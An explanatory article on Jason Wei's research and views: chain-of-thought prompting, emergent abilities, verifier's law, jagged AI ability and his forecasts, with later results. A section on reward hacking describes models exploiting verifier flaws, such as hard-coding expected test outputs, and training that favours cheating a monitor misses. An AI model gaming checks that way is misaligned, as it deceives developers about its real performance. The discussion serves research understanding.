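# Jason Wei on verifier's law, jagged intelligence and the pace of AI progress

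## Jason Wei's work and views before the 2025 essays

Jason Wei is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked at Google, OpenAI and Meta on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Wei's best-known paper, from 2022, showed that large models solve many more maths problems when they write out the intermediate steps. In 2025 he argued that tasks are easier for AI to learn when their results are easier to check, a claim he called verifier's law, and that AI ability will therefore be uneven across tasks. He also argued that progress will speed up without a "fast takeoff", meaning a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. That last view is slightly at odds with his earlier work, because in 2022 he was a leading proponent of the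 idea that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow.

Wei was a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, when he and Bommasani presented that idea to a general audience in *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, where he worked on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He also helped build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare models. One of them, SimpleQA, contains 4,326 factual questions with definite answers. Another, BrowseComp, contains questions whose answers take many rounds of web searching to find. In July 2025 Wei moved to Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

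Wei stayed at Meta for a little over a year. On 18 November 2026 Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the start-up Mercor, announced that Wei was joining as chief scientist. Wei confirmed the move himself, according to 新浪科技's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, and the Hong Kong report now財經's *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor* carried the same announcement. Mercor began in recruitment and now supplies AI developers with specialists, training data and evaluations. For example, a bank analyst might design a realistic task for a model and grade the output. Wei said he joined because data will shape the next stage of AI as more companies train their own models.

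### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2022, people usually gave a language model a new task by few-shot prompting. They put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and added the new question at the end, without changing the model itself. This worked poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the examples, so that each one showed its working before its answer.

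"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" illustrates the method by showing a model a solved example followed by a new question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

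The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used them with every model, without retraining, on four of their five maths benchmarks. The hardest of the five was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary examples | Examples with working |
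|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best score, 55%, had come from a GPT-3 model with extra training on maths problems, paired with a verifier (here, a second model that judged candidate solutions). PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, scored slightly higher with eight examples. Small models got worse because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

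Wei and colleagues also tested two simple explanations of the gain on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that showed the working. The first was that writing more tokens simply gave the model more computation, but replacing the reasoning with a row of dots left the score at 6.4%. The second was that the steps only called up relevant knowledge. In that case they should have helped even when they came after the answer, but that version scored 6.1%. The gain therefore seemed to come from the sequence of steps itself.

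The researchers then read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. They warned against generalising from this, because a model seldom gets a free-form number right by luck but can much more easily pick the right multiple-choice option for bad reasons. An answer key checks only a solution's final answer, which matters for any argument about how easily people or machines can check AI's work.

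### Emergent abilities

Wei saw the jump between small and large models in the table as one case of a general pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Performance stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then rises sharply past some threshold. Their clearest example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved steeply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models did so at 68 billion.

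On their account, then, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. One example is the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can judge if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, which showed that the design was not the obstacle.

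Wei and colleagues did not treat the thresholds as fixed. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance on 14 tasks where the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance, possibly because of better training data. They added that some abilities might never emerge, and that risks might also emerge.

In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps resulted from how answers were scored. They start from the observation that a model's error on individual tokens tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, which the researchers grant is not quite true, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1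 − p).

Suppose a model has to produce a five-token answer, and p, its chance of getting each token right, rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens also falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5, but the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. A benchmark that counts only perfect answers will therefore show almost no progress and then a leap, even though the model has improved steadily. A small test set exaggerates this effect, since a model that is right once in 500 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

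Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on longer answers showed the familiar jump as the models grew when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under two measures that give no partial credit, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

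Wei and his co-authors had already noted in the 2022 paper that exact match can disguise gradual gains. They had found that the probability of the right text improved in small models even while their scores stayed flat, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation of emergence. Wei replied more fully in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. His main argument was that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 does little to show whether the model can add. He agreed that a smoother measure would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict the jump in the measure they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

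He also disputed how widely the objection applies. On one task, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the supposedly smooth measure had a large kink. Some other tasks jumped at the same threshold even with partial credit. On some tasks, performance fell across several model sizes before it rose sharply, and he doubted that any change of measure would smooth out that pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the arithmetic examples, since their formula predicts the jump and new measurements confirmed it. Wei has the stronger argument about forecasting. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford work does not explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) raise a further doubt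 about whether many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities at all. For example, a long program that fails because of one wrong line is of little use, however good the other lines are.

### Smooth averages and sudden tasks

*Some intuitions about large language models*, also from 2023, describes a model's overall loss, its average error in predicting text, as a weighted sum over an enormous number of small tasks, such as grammar, world knowledge, translation and arithmetic. As developers add data and computation, the overall loss falls so smoothly that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Individual tasks can improve at different rates. When the loss goes from 4 to 3, grammar may already be perfect, while maths improves a great deal. Wei noted that, of some 200 tasks, some improve steadily,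 some do not improve at all and some improve suddenly.

This makes his position on emergence narrower than the word suggests. A model can improve suddenly at arithmetic while its average performance across tasks improves smoothly, and the sudden gain is no particular reason to expect one in everything at once. His position also implies that a model will be strong at some things and weak at others at any given time.

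The post also explains why writing out steps helps. Some tokens are easy to predict, while others, such as the answer to a long calculation, take a lot of work. A model that must answer at once has to do all of that work while producing a single token, whereas a chain of thought spreads the work over many tokens.

### Reinforcement learning and o1

In the 2022 experiments, the model took its pattern of reasoning from eight examples that people had written. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a verifier checks each attempt and gives it a score, called the reward. The training procedure then shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The verifier may be an answer key, a suite of tests for a computer program, a proof checker, another model or a person.

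On the cafeteria question, for example, the model writes a hundred solutions. Those that reach the correct answer, 9, earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Training then makes the kind of reasoning in the successful solutions more likely. Someone has to supply the correct answer but doesn't have to write out a worked solution.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 kept improving with more RL and with more time to think about each question. The model placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national Mathematical Olympiad. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that OpenAI gave few details of the training.

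Wei's interests changed with the project. *Thoughts*, the list of short posts on his website, includes "The o1 paradigm", "RL all the time" and "CoT before and after o1" among its 2024 titles. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, written in 2025, he said he had been an "RL diehard" for about a year and explained why he prefers RL to training on human solutions. He argued that imitation is useful at the start, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. Once it succeeds some of the time, it does better to learn from its own attempts, since its strengths differ from those of the people it would be copying. He gave maths word problems as the accepted example. Those problems have an answer key, however, and his preference is much harder to act on where no good verifier exists.

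There is no dated statement from Wei on takeoff or timelines before 2025 to compare with his later argument. None of the titles on his list for 2022 to 2024 mentions either subject, though one of the posts may contain a remark on them. He came closest in expecting, in general terms, that larger models would gain further abilities. The AI Conference's *Jason Wei* (2024), the programme entry for a talk on his six intuitions, likewise said the talk would explain how models "will continue to improve as we scale them", but gave no date or speed.

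## The July 2025 essay on verifier's law

RL only works with a good verifier. In July 2025, Wei published a short essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, about which tasks have one. The "asymmetry" is the difference in effort between solving a task and checking a proposed solution. This difference varies across tasks, so Wei expected AI ability to be uneven, which he calls jagged intelligence.

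### Solving and checking

Sudoku is his simplest example. A player may try many candidates before finding a grid that fits, but anyone can check a finished grid by scanning it. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Questions in BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark that Wei helped build, are also easier to check than to answer. A made-up example might ask for a novelist who trained as a chemist, grew up in a port and won a certain prize. Finding the name could mean visiting hundreds of websites, but someone who already has a name can look it up and compare it with the clues.

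For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. Checking can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it.

Wei stresses that people can often widen the gap by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition maths problem, and good tests do the same for a program, without anyone having to read the code line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

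### The law and its five conditions

Under verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five conditions. The table applies them to fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, to a maths problem with an answer key and to a new diet. Wei himself says the hexagon problem meets all five conditions, but the other verdicts are illustrative.

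| Condition | Meaning | Hexagons | Maths with a key | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fast | Checking takes a few seconds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low noise | The score closely tracks quality | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Yes | No | Partly |

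His reason is that RL changes a model in many small steps. Developers can run a large number of steps if checks are fast and many can run at once, and each step carries more information about what to change if the scores are accurate and finely graded. Wei thinks this speed of iteration also explains why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. Karpathy asks for an environment in which a model can start afresh, make many attempts and earn a reward. Wei's list does not include starting afresh, but this matters for physical tasks, where a failed attempt may use up materials or break something.

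### AlphaEvolve

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. It proposes solutions, scores them with an automatic verifier, and continues the search from the best ones. In the hexagon problem, each solution is an arrangement of 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the hexagons do not overlap and measure the larger hexagon that encloses them. A smaller enclosing hexagon is better, so the system can rank any two valid arrangements and build on small improvements.

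Developers normally train a model on some problems and test it on others, because a model that has only memorised its training problems is of little use. AlphaEvolve, however, can focus on a single problem. Wei accepts that this looks like "overfitting", but thinks it does not matter when the problem is unsolved and a solution would be valuable.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates this kind of search from the RL that produces reasoning models. AlphaEvolve's verifier can check answers to the problem people want solved. In RL on competition maths, the verifier relies on an answer key, which exists only for problems that someone has already solved. The model has to apply its skill to new problems that have no key, where checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it. Wei puts both cases under one law, but an answer key makes maths easier to train on without making unsolved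 problems easier to check.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Low noise matters most on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time and makes 64 independent attempts at each one (these figures are illustrative and not Wei's). The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^64, or about 53%, so the chance of at least one success is about 47%. With a perfect verifier, even this weak model would have a correct attempt to learn from on nearly half of such problems.

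Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. If the model were right half the time, that figure would be about 95% with the same verifier.

The harm depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts them at random, it rewards every right answer but only one wrong answer in twenty, so training on enough attempts still favours right answers. But if it always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind earns the same reward as a right answer and is about five times as common at the start, so training will make it more common still.

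### From "law" to "rule"

The essay exists in two versions, and the one that uses "verifier's rule" is almost certainly the later. Wei used "law" when he announced the essay on X, in a post that OKX, a cryptocurrency site, dates to 16 July 2025. Harry Wong's bilingual edition of Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, from the same month, also uses "law". By November 2025, a link on Wei's website gave the title as "verifier's rule", and the page of Wei's *AI research is a max-performance domain* had the same link in May 2026. NOTA6's *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (roughly, "AI will do whatever is easy to verify"), a 2026 post on a Chinese technical blog, contains the full "rule" text.

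The revision adds a passage on P = NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether two classes of problems are the same. Roughly, a computer can quickly solve the problems in P and quickly check solutions to the problems in NP. Wei writes that his rule is a different kind of claim because it does not specify how long AI would take to solve a problem. The rule also covers physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction or the car shape with the fastest quarter-mile time, provided that people design systems to measure the results quickly and at scale.

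That is a large proviso. Chemists can measure objectively how well a catalyst works, but someone has to make and test each candidate, which is neither fast nor scalable unless a laboratory automates it. For tasks like this, the rule mostly indicates what people would have to build first. The disclaimer about time is also hard to reconcile with the forecast in both versions that AI will solve any solvable problem meeting all five conditions "in the next few years". Wei may mean only that the rule does not predict the amount of computation.

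### How much the law claims

Wei's claim makes more sense as a tendency for AI to learn better, other things being equal, from tasks that are easier to check. Taken literally, "proportional" would require units for verifiability and ease of training, and neither unit exists. Wei also does not explain how to compare a task that is fast but noisy to check with one that is slow but exact.

His evidence for the tendency is one-sided. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, since those that don't would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. A better test would use pairs of tasks that are about equally hard for people but differ in how easy the results are to check.

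Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, because each solution either passes or fails, and suggests averaging the results over many examples. The average can rank models, since one that passes 70 problems out of 100 is better than one that passes 60. But the continuous-reward condition is about ranking solutions to a single problem, and the average doesn't show which of two failed solutions came closer. Schaeffer and colleagues had objected to exact-match scoring for a similar reason.

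Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing Wei recommends at the end of the essay, considers this missing information decisive. His counterexample is prime factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Anyone can check that 101 × 103 = 10,403, but a wrong guess gives no clue about how wrong it is. No published method for ordinary computers can factor the largest numbers used in cryptography in a practical time. Keles concludes that AI needs verifiable progress, as in chess or programming, where a model can compare two attempts and learn from the difference.

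Wei's fifth condition partly addresses this objection, but his short statement of the law does not, since it requires only that a task be possible to solve and easy to verify. Every enormous number has a factorisation, so Wei could exclude factoring them as not "possible to solve" only if "possible" means possible with a realistic amount of computation. Often nobody knows whether a task meets that standard until someone succeeds. Without an independent test of what is possible, a defender of the law can exclude any task at which AI fails.

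### Is checking usually easier?

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. The question matters to them because people may come to rely on AI for work they cannot do themselves.

Wentworth argues that the usual intuition comes from problems that people selected because they are easy to check. As a counterexample, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he had missed and would have paid to avoid. He sees the same problem in outsourcing software, because stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

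In reply to the example about programs, Christiano said that a customer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is unclear whether one stops, the customer can ask for one that obviously does. He added that AI systems could help with checking by looking for flaws in each other's work, since a security flaw in a large program is very hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it. Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice when checking had failed, so a lack of known examples proves little. Christiano thought this was still testable. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise after an explanation.

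Wei concedes with his diet example that checking a solution is often no easier than finding one, and his argument does not need it to be easier in general. But the dispute affects how many useful tasks his law covers. His Instagram example looks weak because a layperson can see whether the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Keles adds that two people would not write the same tests for the same system, so software often lacks an objective truth as well.

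Christiano's remedy only partly carries over to RL. A verifier can give a score of zero to any attempt it cannot follow, but not to a flawed attempt that looks fine, and training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts.

### Reward hacking

This is how reward hacking arises. A model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier without doing the task as intended. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, observes that a verifier which checks only the final answer cannot tell honest work from answers copied from a stolen key. Developers can add a second model to watch for cheating, and Beren expects this to catch many obvious cases. But the monitor's verdict then becomes part of the reward, so training also favours any cheating that the monitor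 misses.

Whether a verifier has low noise therefore depends partly on the model it grades. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* attributes over-optimisation to an optimiser that is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from. A test suite that accurately grades a weak model's programs may misgrade those of a stronger model that can find gaps in the tests.

Wei was aware of the problem and titled a short 2025 note "Unstoppable RL optimization vs unhackable RL environment". A fully unhackable environment may not be achievable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower performance on the true goal. They show that leaving parts of the goal out of the reward or ignoring fine distinctions usually fails to meet this standard.

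In practice, some models learn to exploit a flawed verifier more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through RL. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised the habit much more readily. Reward hacking is therefore a serious limit on the law, but an imperfect verifier does not always lead to it.

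### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence on Wei's forecast about solvable problems. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Roughly, it holds that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. The counterexample is only 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for 87 years, but a computer can quickly calculate the determinant of such a short map. Two inputs with the same output are then enough to show that no map reverses it.

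Long proofs are much harder for people to check, but proof checkers such as Lean help. Once someone has written a proof in Lean's formal language, the program checks mechanically that each step follows. Unlike an answer key, this works for problems that nobody has solved before.

OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is an example. The conjecture is about how many edges it takes to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the answer never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos disproved that version in 2010 with a shape that exceeded the limit by 5%, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial formula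 in the two numbers could serve as a limit.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a 57-page proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that an internal model produced the proof and Lean checked it. The mathematician Gil Kalai announced the result on his blog in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

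A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many claims about which computing problems are too hard to solve quickly depend on. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this proof also has a public Lean version. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 73 theoretical computer science papers that OpenAI had released by 7 October. Some have no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that results without one could have issues.

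Strictly speaking, proofs fall outside Wei's forecast. They broadly meet his first four conditions but not the fifth, because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof and doesn't score how close a failed one came. AI has therefore gone further than he predicted, and a continuous reward looks helpful but not necessary. One possible reason is that a long proof consists of smaller results that a system can check one at a time. Kim had suggested that AI agents could benefit from dividing problems this way. It is unclear how much of the success is due to easy checking, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time or human guidance the Hirsch proof took.

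The forecast is on track but not yet due, since less than a year and a half has passed. It will be hard to score when it is due, because it covers every solvable problem that meets the conditions, and a few famous successes can't establish that. Even Wei's own example is ambiguous, because a verifier can confirm that one arrangement of hexagons is smaller than another, but not that it is the smallest possible. That would require a proof that no better arrangement exists, and such a proof would lack a continuous reward.

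## The autumn 2025 Stanford talk on uneven AI ability

Wei presented verifier's law again in a talk at the Stanford AI Club, as the second of three ideas. The recording was online by 28 October 2025, when Sungsoo Kim (2025) reposted its description in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. Wei's first idea is that abilities become cheap soon after AI acquires them. His third is that AI has a "jagged edge", meaning that it improves at different rates on different tasks. He took this as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff.

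*AI in 2025*, a summary of the talk, describes the disagreement Wei wanted to explain. A quantitative trader thought ChatGPT was cool but could not really do his job, while a researcher at a leading AI laboratory expected to have only two or three years of work left. If AI ability is uneven, both could be right about their own jobs.

### Why known abilities become cheap

Fighter's World writes in *Rationally Understanding AI Capability Limits* that Wei divides AI progress into two stages. First, the leading laboratories spend heavily to reach a new level of ability, such as a higher score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Once performance is good enough, developers focus on lowering the cost of that ability.

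He attributes the fall in cost to adaptive compute, which means using more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. Before o1, developers improved models mainly by making them larger, which made every question more expensive to answer. Suppose a company has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. A model large enough to answer the hard ones immediately might cost 10 cents a question, or $10 in total. A smaller model that reasons at length only when necessary might cost 1 cent for each easy question and 20 cents for each hard one, or $2.90 in total.

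Finding public information also becomes easier. One of Wei's examples is the number of couples who married in Busan, South Korea, in 1983. A person might need hours to find the right national database, while an AI agent can do it in minutes. He expects this to make fields such as coding and personal health more accessible to people without specialist training. He also expects private information to become relatively more valuable, because public information will be available to everyone.

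The evidence on cost strongly supports him. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08). In a shorter version of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing power. Cheaper hardware can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

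Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. That is much faster than the average rate, which would give a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months. Epoch AI had found in earlier work that prices fell unevenly, with the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falling 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level.

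The same example raises a doubt about Wei's explanation. OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, so it could already spend more computation on harder questions. Later models may do this more efficiently, but most of the further fall probably came from other improvements, such as training small models better.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. This is consistent with Wei's two stages. Users can get last year's abilities for much less, but may pay more if they always want the best model.

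### Where "jagged" comes from

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner credits the word "jagged" to a study co-written by the management professor Ethan Mollick, and says Karpathy helped popularise it. Toner, who works at CSET, gave her own talk on the subject in early October 2025. She asks her audience to imagine a set of tasks that seem about equally hard to people. AI does some of them very easily, barely manages others and fails at the rest.

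For example, the best models of late 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA correctly but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Wei's own example is that, for a long time, ChatGPT answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

Verifier's law is one explanation for this pattern. RL works well on maths and code, but where no reliable score exists, a model has to rely more on what it learned from text and from training on other tasks. The venture capital firm Founder Collective goes further, arguing in *Asymmetry of Verification* that the jagged edge is simply verifier's law in practice. But Wei presented the two as separate ideas, and his rules for predicting progress include causes other than verifiability.

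Both strange failures count against the firm's stronger version, because the models failed at tasks that were easy to verify. A program can instantly check which of two decimals is larger, and it can draw any number of pictures with a known number of line crossings. The training text may even have pushed the model toward the wrong decimal answer, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software version numbers. Verifiability is probably a better guide to how quickly developers can fix a weakness, once they decide to, than to where the weaknesses are at a given moment.

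### Wei's rules of thumb

*Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, another summary of the talk, gives his rules for where AI will improve fastest. AI improves faster at digital tasks than at physical ones, as he had argued in the July essay, and faster where there is a lot of data. Tasks that are easy for people also tend to be easier for AI, although AI can exceed human limits where a task involves, say, reading an enormous number of documents.

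The last rule has an exception when a task has a single clear metric, because RL can then make up for missing data. Wei's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It did not need records of human games because the rules determine who won, so every game it played gave it new data to learn from.

The rule about human difficulty is the weakest of these. If it were reliable, AI ability would not look jagged to people. Competition maths is very hard for almost everyone, yet AI mastered it early, while models have struggled to compare 9.11 with 9.9, which people find easy. The rule may still help within one kind of task, since a model will usually solve easy maths problems before hard ones.

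The table applies the rules to three tasks. Wei discussed all three kinds of work, but the individual verdicts are illustrative.

| Rule | Software | Translating Tlingit | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy for people | No | For fluent speakers | For trained plumbers |
| Much data | Yes | No | Little on physical movements |
| Single clear metric | Often, if good tests exist | No | Partly |

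Software development favors AI on every factor except its difficulty for humans. AI developers have huge amounts of code to train models on, and a model can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds.

Tlingit is an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada with very few fluent speakers. Founder Collective uses it to explain why a system that can solve Olympiad problems may fail at a translation that a native speaker finds easy. The firm says that Tlingit translation fails only one of Wei's criteria, the amount of data. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the task as "unverifiable at scale". If translation into Tlingit had a clear metric that a computer could apply, Wei's exception would let RL make up for the missing text. But checking a translation requires either a good existing translation to compare it with or a fluent speaker to judge it,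 and Tlingit has few of either, so translations are also hard to verify.

Plumbing fails for another reason. It is fairly easy to verify a repair by checking whether the pipe still leaks, but every attempt takes time and materials, and a robot can't make a million attempts overnight in a million different kitchens. Haircuts have the same problem, and people also disagree about what a good one looks like. Of the conditions in the July essay, plumbing mainly fails the one that many checks can run at once, while hairdressing also lacks an objective truth.

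Toner's examples from science show that physical tasks differ in how much automation helps. In some materials research, it removes much of the physical obstacle because a machine can mix a compound and measure its properties, so a system can run many experiments without help. It removes very little of the obstacle for her husband, a chemist, who builds a part in a machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, tries to figure out why and builds another.

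### The forecasts for particular tasks

Apart from AI research, which he thought AI could automate by 2027, Wei's views on particular tasks were mostly rankings without dates.

| Task | Wei's view in autumn 2025 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths and coding | AI is already strong | True when he said it |
| Translation between major languages | AI is already strong | True when he said it |
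| Software development | AI will accelerate it heavily | Correct |
| Languages with few speakers | Progress will be slower | No measure or date |
| Plumbing and hairdressing | Probably very hard for AI | No measure or date |
| A date night that satisfies his girlfriend | Impossible | A joke |

The software forecast has held up well. In 2026 the newsletter Latent Space tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on practical work, using more than 20 billion tokens, and concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. OpenAI advertises that the model can install and test software by itself and deal with problems that appear on the screen. The forecast was not especially risky, though, since AI was already changing programming when Wei gave the talk.

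The forecasts about slow progress are harder to judge, because "probably very hard" is compatible both with a robot that repairs simple leaks in 2028 and with no such robot before 2050. A more useful forecast would specify a task, a success rate and a date, such as fixing a leaking tap in nine out of ten unfamiliar homes by 2030. For Tlingit, it would predict how quickly fluent speakers' ratings of translations will improve compared with ratings for a language such as Spanish.

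Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence, but this forecast at least has a date when people can check it.

### Toner's other causes

Toner lists the difficulty of verification as one of four causes of jaggedness. Business strategy is an example, because a company may not know for years whether its strategy was good. Arranging a child's summer camps is another example. It isn't intellectually demanding, but a good plan depends on dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going, and all of this would be hard to turn into a reward.

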